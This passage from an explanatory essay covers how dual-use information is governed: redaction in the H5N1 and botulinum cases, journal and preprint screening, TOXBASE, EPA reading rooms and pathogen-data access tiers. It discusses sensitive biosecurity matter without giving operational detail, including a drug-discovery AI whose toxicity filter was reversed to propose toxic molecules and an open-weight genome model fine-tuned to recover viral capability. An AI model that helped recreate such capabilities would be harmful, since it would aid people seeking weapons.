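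Even if an authority had been willing to run the redaction scheme, the risk of a leak would have grown with each laboratory that received the details. If 200 laboratories received them and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%.

In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's with further changes to the text. Both appeared that year, Fouchier's after it received the Dutch export licence. The manuscripts had changed and the board's preferred option had turned out not to exist, so its approval doesn't necessarily mean it thought the details were harmless. The board also urged the government to quickly develop a way to give controlled access to sensitive results.

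Licensing readers as well as laboratories could supply the missing authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* included federal licences for researchers who do such experiments and see the results among its options for Congress. It warned that this and the other strict options might reduce the number and quality of studies.

### The botulinum sequence

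Two years later, a journal did publish research on a toxin without its genetic sequence. Researchers at California's public health department had found a supposedly new botulinum toxin in bacteria from a baby with botulism. It would have been the first new type since 1970. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reported in October 2013 that the researchers withheld the sequence so that nobody could make the toxin before an antitoxin existed.

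The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally required authors to put such sequences in a public database, but it waived the rule and published two papers without the sequence. The journalist Helen Branswell reported that the editors planned to add it to the scientific record once there was an antitoxin. Fouchier, whose own paper had caused controversy, asked why the Californians had not waited until then to publish. David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, replied that the discovery was important enough for scientists to know about immediately.

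Authors and editors made this decision largely on their own. The researchers had consulted several federal agencies, but the NSABB took no part. *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014), a short note by a US official, states that the government did not recommend withholding the sequence and placed no conditions on publication.

Casadevall and colleagues praised the journal and wrote that they knew of no earlier redaction for security reasons in the life sciences. They also noted that nobody had settled who counts as a responsible scientist, who may see the sequence, how others would confirm the finding or make an antidote, who would preserve the data, or whether the secrecy would ever end.

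In this case the answers came from other laboratories, after the California team gave the bacterial strain to researchers whom the government had already vetted under the select agent rules. A laboratory that has the organism can sequence its genes, so the licensing system for materials ended up determining who could learn the information. Other scientists could not check the claim until they had the strain, and they were relieved when they did. Robert Tauxe of the CDC told Connecticut Public (2014) that the toxin appeared to be a natural hybrid of two known ones and did not seem to pose a new threat.

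Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the sequence in December 2014, about 14 months after the first papers. According to a later CIDRAP report, there was apparently still no published evidence that existing antitoxins worked, but the FDA scientists knew of the CDC's early results. The CDC's full study, published in June 2015, found that a licensed antitoxin completely blocked the toxin in mice and in cells. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the Californians had got a different result because they used an older military antitoxin that may have been weaker.

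Redaction made the Californians' mistake harder to correct, since outsiders need the missing part to test whether anyone had good reason to remove it.

Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the NSABB, thought that the researchers had behaved responsibly and that the journal had found an effective way to spread the warning without the recipe. But he and others believed the strain could have gone to other laboratories sooner, perhaps even before publication. He also objected to withholding the sequence from everyone. The researchers could have shared it confidentially under the kind of contract that laboratories use to exchange materials. Because they did not, others had to work it out again. Keim suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date for its release.

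The health department replied that the situation was unusual for its staff and that, with no immediate threat, it had chosen to proceed carefully. It had also handed control of the strain to the federal government. This is a fair defence of how it handled the first few weeks, but a weaker defence of going a year without any arrangement for sharing the sequence.

Redaction was easier here than with bird flu for reasons that had little to do with the journals. The researchers wanted it, few laboratories needed the sequence urgently, and most of those that did were already in a licensing scheme. An antitoxin also seemed achievable within a few years, and the secrecy could end then. Secrecy about the H5N1 mutations had no comparable end date, and many more people had a claim to see them. David Relman, an NSABB member who had opposed full publication of the flu papers, supported the botulinum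 redaction but told Scientific American that such cases should stay rare.

### Why editors almost never refuse a paper

In 2011 David Patrone, David Resnik and Lisa Chin surveyed 127 editors in chief, who together handled about 292 life-science journals. None of the editors had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone. This may be because dangerous papers are rare, because editors recognise them but respond with something milder than refusal, or because editors don't recognise them.

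The survey mostly supports the last explanation. Only 11 of the 127 editors had any experience of biosecurity review, so the other 116 had hardly had the chance to refuse a paper. Eleven is too few to show how common refusals are. Even if nearly a quarter of all editors with such experience had refused a paper, a random sample of 11 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them.

Of the 155 journals that replied to an earlier survey of 400 by Resnik and colleagues, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that one editor had reviewed papers that turned out to be dual use without ever having heard the term, and that another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. Authors were not much better placed to notice a problem. Harris cites British researchers who held seminars with some 3,000 life scientists between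 2004 and 2008 and found that very few had considered how someone might misuse their work.

Editors' unwillingness to act is a weaker explanation for the lack of policies. About three-quarters of the 127 editors accepted a duty to consider biosecurity, and roughly a third agreed that national security might sometimes require "censorship". But nine in ten journals without a policy had no plans to write one. Policies have since become more common, and roughly half of the leading life-science journals now have a relevant one, compared with 22% of leading AI journals.

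ASM's record is better evidence that dangerous papers are rare, because people there do look for them. Its editors have had access to specialists for years, and its journals have still not refused or redacted a paper. The NSABB's record of six manuscripts in a decade is also consistent with this, although the board saw only what the government sent it. Neither record fully rules out the possibility that reviewers find dangerous papers and choose not to block them. A reviewer who believes strongly in open science may see the danger in a paper and approve it anyway, and the record will look the same as if there had been no danger.

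Journals have refused such papers, though very few refusals are on record. Nightingale cites an editor who told an international meeting in 2008 that her journal had rejected two manuscripts, one on anthrax and the other on smallpox. Its author would not make the changes she wanted to the smallpox manuscript and later published it elsewhere, which shows the weakness of leaving each journal to decide alone.

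Counts of refused papers also miss some interventions. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes editors persuading authors on several occasions to remove or modify details. This is hard to reconcile with Casadevall and colleagues' belief that the botulinum papers were the first to be redacted, unless the earlier changes were small or private. An editor may also have both scientific and security reasons to reject a paper. The NSABB thought that correcting the science in the anthrax vaccine manuscript would probably remove the security concern too, and an editor who had rejected it for poor methods would not have counted it as a biosecurity refusal.

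The survey is therefore poor evidence that editors had found the right balance. Most of them had never tried to strike one.

### Why review at submission comes late

By the time an editor receives a manuscript, the experiment is over. Any new organism is already in a freezer, and several people know how to make it. Other people may also know the results. Harris notes that scientists describe their work in grant proposals, emails, conference talks and online posts long before submitting it to a journal.

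A late reviewer also faces people with strong reasons to want the paper published. Authors need it for their careers and their next grant. Harris adds that members of university committees may hesitate to obstruct a colleague who could later review their own work, that agencies dislike restricting research they paid for, and that editors see restrictions as an attack on a basic principle of science. Even the NSABB gets its money and staff from the National Institutes of Health, which sponsors much of the research in question.

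At the 2008 meeting, editors said they were not comfortable being the only gatekeepers and asked for review from the start of a project, through the funding decision and beyond. The American Society for Microbiology's 2023 letter, *ASM Responds to White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, also calls for someone to flag the riskiest research well before publication. The government's policies on funding risky experiments are meant to do this, but they have the gaps described in the previous section.

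Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, designed a procedure in which reviewers score the probability and the impact of misuse, each on a five-point scale, before, during and after a project (*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, 2025). The two scores place the project in one of four categories. A low-risk project proceeds freely, a high-risk one may continue with limits on publishing its methods or data, and in rare cases the work stops. An early score lets everyone agree on what to publish before anyone has a finished paper to defend.

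Early review cannot replace review at publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* observes that many concerns become apparent only when scientists write up what they found. The botulinum toxin, for example, came from a sick child, and no grant committee could have foreseen it. Journals can also support the earlier checks. Harris suggests that they could jointly refuse research that has bypassed a required review or broken an agreed communication plan. Editors would find this easier than judging how dangerous a virus is, and authors would gain little by submitting elsewhere.

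### What preprints change

A preprint is a manuscript that scientists post online before any journal has reviewed it, so a microbiologist can publish a result that could be misused before a journal has checked it. *Preprinting Microbiology* noted that traditional microbiology journals had screening procedures and oversight committees for such results, and warned that preprint servers needed something similar.

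If a journal asks for cuts after the preprint is public, it is too late to withhold the information, and the cuts may do harm. They would create what Bostrom described as an attention hazard, because anyone who compares the preprint with the published paper can see which passages an expert thought dangerous.

In September 2025 WHO brought journal publishers, editors and one preprint publisher together to discuss these problems. They compared author declarations, expert review and procedures for escalating difficult papers, all of which resemble parts of ASM's process. They also discussed definitions that differ between publishers, researchers who are unaware of the issue, and the weakness that alternative routes to publication create. *Governance of dual-use research*, WHO's summary of the meeting, calls for more consistent assessments, more expertise in new fields such as AI, better education,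 and better management of sensitive data and code. Atlas had already asked for a common approach in 2003.

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much sensitive material preprints contain. They collected 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a large biology server whose checks, they say, put speed ahead of detailed risk assessment. They used only titles and abstracts. A keyword search based on American and Australia Group lists narrowed the set to 2,361 papers, or 4.5%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

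The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. Of these, 114 met a criterion for dual-use research of concern, 142 met one for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and some met both. This share doesn't apply to bioRxiv as a whole, because the keyword search had already excluded more than 95% of the papers. If the other papers that passed the search resemble the 1,000, the model would flag about 550 in all, roughly 1% of the collection.

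The validation is limited. Sharma and colleagues ran the model on 500 bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had excluded and on 500 random papers from arXiv, a server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. Average scores were close to zero for both groups, compared with 1.16 for the selected papers. These results show that the model can distinguish pathogen research from other research, but not that it can distinguish a dangerous pathogen paper from a harmless one, which is the hard part of an editor's job.

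The scores also depended heavily on the model. With a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the selected papers averaged only 0.19. GPT-4.1's own scores varied between runs. On a common measure where 1 means perfect agreement between runs and 0 means no better than chance, agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the criterion. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached the level that statisticians accept for exploratory work, and none reached the level for firm conclusions. Sharma and colleagues did not compare the scores with human judgement on a large scale, and they say that a flag measures neither intent nor the ability to cause harm.

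The full papers could be more revealing than their abstracts, since methods and supplementary files hold most of the practical detail. The study is best read as a test of whether a server could sort its submissions with little effort, and on that question the results are fairly encouraging. About 550 flags over two years is five or six a week, which a small group of specialists could read. They would need authority to hold a paper while they read it, and the author could still post it on another server in the meantime.

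## How toxicologists control access to poisons information

Health workers consult a clinical poisons database thousands of times a day and often need an answer within minutes. The toxicologists who run it therefore have a different task from a journal editor, who usually decides once whether a result becomes public.

Britain's poisons database, TOXBASE, belongs to the National Poisons Information Service. Specialists began advising British doctors by telephone in the 1960s. Calls increased, many of them about fairly simple cases, so in 1983 a Scottish unit put its advice on an early computer network for registered health staff. TOXBASE moved to the internet in August 1999, and British health workers should now check it before telephoning for advice.

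TOXBASE has grown a great deal since. The National Poisons Information Service (2025) reports that users opened 3,233,268 pages in the year to March 2025. By then the database had 21,056 pages on products and plants, as well as pages on antidotes and general guidance. British users most often looked up paracetamol, the common painkiller.

### What an entry is for

An entry helps a clinician decide whether a patient can stay at home, needs watching or needs treatment. According to the Specialist Pharmacy Service, which advises NHS staff on medicines, it starts with a box listing when someone needs a medical assessment. It then gives symptoms, case reports, information on how the substance moves through the body, and step-by-step advice on management.

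The advice changes often. Staff wrote or updated 4,041 pages in 2024–25, and the Specialist Pharmacy Service tells users not to keep printouts for later. Edinburgh Clinical Toxicology's *TOXBASE* says that all the directors of the poisons service approve each entry.

Clinicians should call the poisons service if the case is severe or complex, the patient has other serious health problems, the poison is unknown, or they are still unsure what to do after checking TOXBASE. A specialist in poisons information, typically with a background in science, nursing or pharmacy, takes the call and passes the hardest cases to a consultant toxicologist. In 2024–25, consultants took 2,487 of the 44,717 calls about patients, or 5.6%.

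People with access to good guidance do not always follow it. A coroner asked the service about a patient who had died after taking sedatives. Hospital staff had not monitored the patient for as long as TOXBASE recommends after giving one of the antidotes, and the service's consultant thought appropriate treatment might have prevented the death.

### Who can log in

NHS staff can register themselves online, as can people with email addresses from the UK Health Security Agency, the Ministry of Defence or a British university. The service validates the address. According to the Specialist Pharmacy Service's instructions, people registering for the mobile app also give a professional registration number. The applicant immediately receives an email and clicks a link in it to finish registering.

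This check is quick and fairly light. The link confirms that the applicant can open a mailbox at an approved institution, but hospitals and universities also give addresses to accountants and historians. A registration number is better evidence of someone's job, provided that somebody checks it against the professional register.

Until recently, most users logged in through a single account shared by the staff of their hospital department or general practice. The poisons service introduced individual accounts for the website in May 2024, but in March 2025 British users still opened only 13.4% of pages through them. At the end of that month there were 56,925 individual accounts and 4,338 registered departments. The Specialist Pharmacy Service now says that the shared accounts for general practices and other NHS units no longer exist.

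Personal logins make the records more useful because they can show who looked something up, whereas a shared login shows only which department did. When a British hospital opens an entry on certain "chemicals of interest", the service already helps staff manage the patient and alerts the Health Security Agency. A look-up can therefore give an early sign of a chemical incident.

Companies and foreign hospitals can subscribe to the service. *Navigating through toxicological data* describes subscriptions for a single department and for all the units in a hospital or region. In March 2025 the service had 202 registered departments in 57 other countries. It gives many poison centres in poorer countries free or cheaper access. Users outside the NHS may need to negotiate access, subject to the Health Security Agency's approval.

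Moving to the internet changed the service's work greatly. Registered users increased almost tenfold between 2000 and 2004, although only about half of them used the database even once a year. Annual logins rose from 102,352 to 368,079. Telephone calls fell by more than half, while total contacts by web and telephone rose by 50%. These figures don't measure whether patients did any better. The people who compiled them also edited TOXBASE, but counts of logins and calls leave little room for interpretation.

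### Why members of the public cannot register

The official reasons for keeping the public out of TOXBASE concern the database's purpose. In March 2004 the Countess of Mar, a member of the House of Lords, asked whether people could see its entries under the rules on environmental information. The health minister, Lord Warner, replied that TOXBASE was for health professionals, that the government had no current plans to open it to the public, and that it was not a source of information on environmental effects, according to Hansard (2004), the record of parliamentary debates. The countess also asked for a copy of the pesticide entries to be placed in the Lords library. Warner answered a week later, also in Hansard, that healthcare workers could see them all in the database.

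Neither answer mentioned poisoners. *TOXBASE*, a public description of the database by the National Poisons Information Service, also rules out public access but does not mention misuse. For a time the service even sold the app for £6.99 to users without an official email address, but it withdrew the paid version in May 2024 for what it called operational reasons.

The service does worry about dangerous information outside TOXBASE. Its 2025 report describes a rise in self-harm involving one chemical, and recommends working with internet and search companies to make websites about suicide harder to find. Its staff may well have similar worries about TOXBASE, but the official explanations don't mention them, and it would be a mistake to treat the database as a proven security measure.

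Capacity is a better-documented concern. The service says its telephone lines could not absorb the extra calls if TOXBASE became unavailable. It already misses its target of answering 95% of calls within five minutes, having answered 87.2% in that time in 2024–25.

Arrangements in Ireland also suggest that secrecy is not the main concern. The National Poisons Information Service's *Advice for Members of Public* sends people in Britain to their doctor or an NHS helpline, but people in the Republic of Ireland can ring their national poisons centre directly. When that centre is closed, the British service takes calls from the Irish public under contract, even though it does not take them from the public in Britain.

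The parent in Coventry can call NHS 111 instead. *A survey of poison control centers worldwide* describes this arrangement, in which nurses with access to TOXBASE answer the public's questions. Such helplines account for 23.4% of the TOXBASE pages that British users open. Helpline staff who are unsure call the poisons service. In 2024–25 they made 20,940 calls to it about patients, nearly half of all the patient calls it received.

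Almost all of those calls (98.3%) concerned people with no symptoms or minor ones. The service referred 6,502 of the patients to an emergency department and says it prevented up to 14,438 other referrals. It prevented that many only if the helplines would otherwise have sent every one of those patients to hospital.

The service gives the public more access to its information on pregnancy. Its specialist unit publishes leaflets on a public website, which received over two million hits in 2024–25. Anyone can also read summaries of the evidence on each drug, but only registered professionals can read the full reviews. Even professionals seem to find the summaries sufficient, since users opened almost 42,000 of them that year, compared with 18,300 full reviews. These tiers reflect how much detail a reader needs, whereas managers of pathogen data sort information into tiers for security.

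### Poison centres and open databases

Anyone in the United States can call a poison centre. At the Minnesota Regional Poison Center, specially trained pharmacists answer free calls day and night. America's Poison Centers (2026) reports that the country's 53 centres handled 2,418,426 cases in 2024, including requests for information. Per person, that is about eleven times the number of patient calls the British service takes, though the British figure excludes people whom NHS 111 helped without calling a specialist.

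A telephone specialist can control what a caller learns without first checking who they are. The specialist can ask what happened, when, and how the patient is now, and then say what to do next. A parent gets the advice they need without the rest of the entry. Someone with bad intentions could invent a patient, but would have to answer questions about the patient and would mostly hear treatment advice.

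Much of toxicology is open to anyone. For years the US National Library of Medicine ran TOXNET, a free collection of toxicology databases. The library's *TOXNET* (2015) describes the service's users as scientists, health professionals and the general public. TOXNET averaged between 1,000 and 2,000 queries a month in 1997 and 437,500 by 2015. The library later closed it as a separate service. According to the library's *How to access TOXNET information*, the material on chemical hazards moved to PubChem, the library's open chemistry database, and the literature searches moved to PubMed.

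*Web of venom*, a review of data sources for research on animal toxins, notes that PubChem includes toxicity data and guidance on medical management. The review adds that most clinical databases of this kind serve poison centres and admit only registered health professionals. An ordinary reader can therefore look up how toxic many substances are, but usually cannot use the clinical guidance that specialists base on this data.

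Restricting access to TOXBASE has limited power to stop a poisoner, who can look elsewhere. It could still have some value, because a well-organised database would save a poisoner some searching, but no one knows how much it has deterred anyone. The clinical case for the restriction is easier to make. An anxious parent who misreads an entry may wrongly decide to stay at home, and a trained person on the telephone is less likely to misread it.

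### Reading rooms for chemical accidents

American officials did restrict one kind of toxicological information explicitly for security. Factories, water plants and other sites with large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan. One part of the plan describes the effects an accident could have beyond the site, including in the worst case, such as how far a toxic cloud might travel and how many people live within its reach.

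Those facts are useful to residents and their fire brigade, but also to someone choosing a target. A law of August 1999 required the government to weigh these uses against each other before deciding how to release the information. The EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) explains that officials assessed how much publication would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime. They then put only the least risky items online and kept the full scenarios on paper in reading rooms.

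The Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) sets out several ways to see the information, with different checks for each.

| Route | Who can use it | Check | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reading room, any site in the country | Anyone | Government photo ID, a signature and a signed statement that they have not exceeded the limit | Full scenarios for up to ten sites a month |
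| Federal reading room, local sites | People who live or work in the area | Proof of home or workplace and a signature | Full scenarios for all local sites |
| Local emergency planning committee | Anyone, if the committee offers access | None required | Full scenarios for local sites |
| Address checker | Anyone | None | Whether an address may be within reach of an accident |
| Online database | Anyone | None | Technical assumptions, such as wind speed |

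Visitors to a reading room may take notes but may not photocopy or remove the plans. Most rooms require an appointment. According to EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, visitors should request the plans for particular sites several days ahead so that staff can print them.

The monthly limit mainly stops people from collecting every site's plan. Roughly 12,000 sites file plans, so one person reading ten a month would need about a century to read them all. The limit does much less to stop someone interested in a single plant. It also depends heavily on visitors' honesty, because they certify for themselves how many sites they have seen, and federal staff generally may not index the sign-in sheets by name.

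Officials face stricter rules than visitors. Federal, state and local officials can face criminal penalties for releasing the scenarios without authority, as can researchers who have received them under a special arrangement. The ban also covers national or statewide rankings of sites based on the scenarios, which would amount to a list of targets.

State and local officials may nonetheless tell residents the results for a particular plant, orally or in writing, as long as they do not use the format of the plan or of the government's database. This fits the aim of the law, because residents can learn how an accident at a nearby plant would affect them without officials releasing a complete set of files that anyone could sort by the number of people at risk.

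### Security and the right to know

The rules were still in force in August 2026. EPA's list of rooms, last updated in November 2025, shows none in 13 states, including Minnesota, Oregon and Virginia. People there have to travel to another state unless their local committee chooses to offer access.

Hardly anyone uses the rooms. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a paper prepared in 2025 to renew the scheme's paperwork, counts 55 rooms and 36 visits from 2022 to 2024. The visits were apparently all at EPA's headquarters in Washington, so the total may omit people who used a room run by the Department of Justice. EPA contacted several state and local agencies for an earlier renewal, and none had recorded a visit.

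Coming Clean, an environmental campaign group, points out that people can get general information about these sites elsewhere but can see the worst-case scenarios and the number of people at risk only in the reading rooms. The government accepts part of the argument for openness. EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* says making the plans public improves accident prevention and emergency response.

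EPA links the low numbers partly to a website that republishes information about the sites, which it expected to make most visits unnecessary. If Coming Clean is right, the website cannot fully replace a visit because it lacks the scenarios. Low interest is another possible explanation. EPA assumes only about 322 enquiries a year to its address checker, which people can use without an appointment or a journey. But people won't look for a reading room if they have never heard of the hazard, and others may decide that going to one is too much trouble.

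Twelve visits a year is poor evidence that residents are well served, and nobody can tell from the sign-in sheets whether the rules have prevented an attack. The sheets do show a drawback of restricting access this way. Almost every adult has the right to read the files, but very few do, because the rules require them to travel, show identification and take notes by hand.

The regulations allow EPA to set up a less cumbersome version, a central database that people could read on a screen but not copy. The ban on copying would be harder to enforce now than in 2000, because anyone with a phone can photograph a screen and software can turn the picture into text. Such a ban is easier to enforce when a member of staff is in the room.

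### When software proposes the toxic molecules

Poisons databases and reading rooms control access to information that somebody has already gathered. In 2022 a small American drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, showed that software could suggest toxic molecules that nobody had on record. The company used AI to propose new medicines, with a filter to reject candidates that were likely to be toxic. To test how someone might misuse the technology, its scientists reversed the filter. In under six hours the system produced about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules.

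Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described the test in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. They reported that the reversal had worked but withheld the list of candidates and the altered model. In Bostrom's terms, this avoided most of the data hazard but accepted an idea hazard. They acknowledged that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

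The company had outside advice on the decision. It had prepared the work for a conference organised by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Cédric Invernizzi of that laboratory and Filippa Lentzos, who studies arms control at King's College London, became co-authors. Both knew the subject, but as co-authors they also had an interest in seeing the paper published.

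Chemists who doubted the practical danger pointed out that listing a molecule is far from making a weapon. The scientists had made none of the molecules and had not checked whether anyone could. A predicted toxicity may also be wrong, and an attacker has little need for a new poison when known ones are already lethal. These are strong objections to the more alarming headlines, but they do not rule out danger from reversing the filter, because some of the candidates could be both toxic and possible to make. As with the botulinum sequence, outsiders cannot check this without the information that the scientists withheld, and in this case they were right to withhold it.

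Urbina and colleagues suggested that developers of such models could keep them on their own servers, let others query them there, and release code and data only on request. Companies that run AI assistants already have this kind of control, and some use it to block certain questions about toxicology.

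## Restricted access to pathogen data

If data is released only on request, as Urbina and colleagues suggested for AI models that design molecules, someone has to judge the requests. Medical researchers have reviewed such requests for human genetic data for years, to protect the privacy of the people it came from. Some biosecurity and AI researchers now want similar controls on data that could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

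### How a data access committee works

Suppose a geneticist at an American university wants to compare the DNA of several thousand heart patients. The records are in dbGaP, NIH's Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. Anyone can read a summary of the study, but downloading individual patients' records requires approval from a data access committee.

The geneticist selects the datasets and describes the planned research. The system then sends the request to a signing official at the university, who must review and co-sign it before the committee sees it, according to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*. FaceBase, a database of research on the face and skull, requires this official to have authority to legally bind the institution. By signing, the official confirms that the applicant works there and makes the university answerable for what its staff do with the data.

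The committee mainly asks whether the project fits what the patients agreed to when they gave their samples. If it approves the project, an agreement between the geneticist, the university and NIH takes effect that day. The geneticist may use the records only for the purpose stated in the request, so a study of depression in the same patients would need new approval.

Most NIH databases also require applicants to explain how they will protect the data. Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets* gives the university's researchers standard wording to describe its secure computing system, and forbids them to connect to that system from personal laptops when working with NIH data. Access to dbGaP normally lasts a year. Researchers must then either report on their progress and renew, or close the project and destroy the data.

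Unlike the FBI's check for select agents, this procedure examines what a person wants to do. But *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that committees can take months, that scientists have complained of arbitrary or unexplained decisions, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. Academics were also annoyed that only federal employees sit on the dbGaP committees. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) notes that this left academics no say in who could use data they had often collected themselves.

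NIH's All of Us programme, which gathers health data from American volunteers, vets researchers instead of reviewing each request. The researcher's institution signs a contract accepting responsibility for them, and 1,038 institutions had done so by December 2024. The researcher takes a course, passes an exam and accepts a code of conduct. They can then start a new study without asking a committee, provided they publish a description of it. More sensitive data, such as whole genomes, are in a tier with tighter access.

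The All of Us programme can place more trust in researchers because individual records never leave its computers. Researchers run their analyses there and take away only the results. A model trained inside the system also has to stay there, which is a problem for AI developers. The National Academies therefore doubt that All of Us is a suitable template for biological training data in general, though they think it shows that a model could run alongside its data in a closed environment.

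NIH has meanwhile proposed extending controlled access. According to FABBS (2026), a federation of American behavioural and brain science societies, the draft policy names 11 types of data and would apply to nearly all NIH-supported research that generates human data. NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) collects responses to a consultation that ran from December 2025 to March 2026.

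### GISAID and the terms of sharing

Virologists share flu and coronavirus sequences through a less restrictive system called GISAID, which opened in 2008. Some countries with bird flu outbreaks had hesitated to put sequences in open databases because a better-equipped laboratory abroad could publish first, or a company could use the sequences to develop a vaccine that the country could not afford. To address these concerns, GISAID requires users to identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and not pass the sequences to anyone outside the system.

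This is a form of *registered access*, in which people can use a database only after someone has checked their identity and role. No committee reviews what each user plans to do. Laboratories have shared well over 15 million coronavirus genomes through GISAID, which suggests they found the terms at least tolerable.

Many scientists objected to GISAID's restrictions. In early 2021, hundreds signed an open letter asking colleagues to put coronavirus sequences in fully open databases. GISAID's ban on redistribution made it hard to combine its sequences with other data, or to publish the sequences behind a result so that readers could check it. Defenders of GISAID replied that laboratories in poorer countries might share less without its protection.

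The most serious dispute came in March 2023. Chinese scientists had uploaded to GISAID genetic data from swabs they took at the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. Researchers elsewhere downloaded the data, found traces of raccoon dogs and other animals, and presented their analysis to the World Health Organization. GISAID accused them of breaking its terms by presenting an analysis ahead of the scientists who had collected the swabs, and temporarily suspended their access. The researchers denied this and said they had offered to collaborate.

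Critics also complained that they could not tell who within GISAID made such decisions or how to challenge them. That is a serious weakness in a database that so much of the world's virus surveillance relies on. Requiring users to give credit is reasonable, but whoever enforces that rule can also cut off scientists who are studying how a pandemic began, and those scientists need a way to appeal.

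### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, proposes a system of five Biosecurity Data Levels to prevent misuse, which dbGaP and GISAID were not designed to do. The levels classify data by what an AI model could learn from them, and each higher level adds controls to those of the level below.

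| Level | Data it covers | Access rule | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Logs of who took what and why, limits on bulk downloads, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| 2 | Data on which species a virus infects, how stable it is and whether tests detect it, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help trace a leak |
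| 3 | Data on how well viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use | A secure research environment, decoy records |
| 4 | Data on variants that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains, for families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | As level 3, with facial recognition and a full record of the data's history |

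For example, the genetic sequence of a flu virus from a duck would, on its own, be at level 1. Data showing which of the virus's mutations affect what species it can infect would be at level 2 or higher, and data on the mutations at issue in the H5N1 papers would probably be at level 4.

The secure environments at the two highest levels would work much like that of All of Us. Approved scientists would run their code inside the environment, and before they could take anything out, staff would check it for dangerous biological content as well as privacy risks. Bloomfield and colleagues would generally not let anyone take out a model trained on the most hazardous data. That restriction makes sense because the model could contain much of the restricted information, but it would frustrate scientists who wanted to build a tool for others to use.

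The restrictions are tighter for data that link a genetic change to its effect on how the virus behaves. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that cells and bodies are so complicated that a model would have difficulty predicting from a sequence alone how easily a virus spreads or how ill it makes people. Experiments supply this link by measuring those effects, but they are expensive and need expert staff, so an attacker could not easily produce the data independently.

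Bloomfield and colleagues call this an assumption that needs testing. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If models can learn enough that way, most of the hazard would come from level 1 data, and the strictest controls would apply to the wrong data.

The levels cover only viruses because the proposal is concerned with pandemics, so data on plague, anthrax or botulinum toxin would be at level 0. The levels also apply only to new data, so existing public data would stay public. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where no one can track who downloads them. Axios also reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues say the researchers endorsed the broader idea of data controls.

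Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants, which would close a gap in American policies on risky experiments.

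The board would find it hard to make the rules objective. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older policies for asking scientists what they can "reasonably" anticipate from an experiment, but they use the same phrase in their own definitions when describing what a model might learn. They expect the board to replace it with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Until then, two committees could disagree about a dataset as easily as about an experiment.

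Compliance could also be a problem in universities. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees warns that such committees reward open code and models, and that few would give credit for a restricted release. The warning concerns AI tools, but it would also apply to scientists who have to restrict access to a dataset.

### What models lose without viral data

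Restricting pathogen data is worthwhile only if models need the data. Some developers have partly tested this by leaving viruses out of their training data. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when viral proteins were excluded. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses after its developers left out viruses that infect complex organisms, including people.

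Others can fill these gaps later. Evo 2 has *open weights*, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the model's files. Some of the researchers behind the data levels trained it further on sequences from viruses that infect people. It became better than the original Evo 2 at predicting sequences of human viruses it had not seen, and at predicting which coronavirus variants would evade immunity. The comparison doesn't show whether it caught up with a model trained on viruses from the start. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same weakness in the first Evo model.

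Leaving hazardous data out of a model's training therefore gives limited protection if the model's files and the data are both public. Bloomfield and colleagues sensibly conclude that the data also needs access controls. They add that these controls could make it safer to release models openly, since outsiders would find it harder to get the data that the developer left out.

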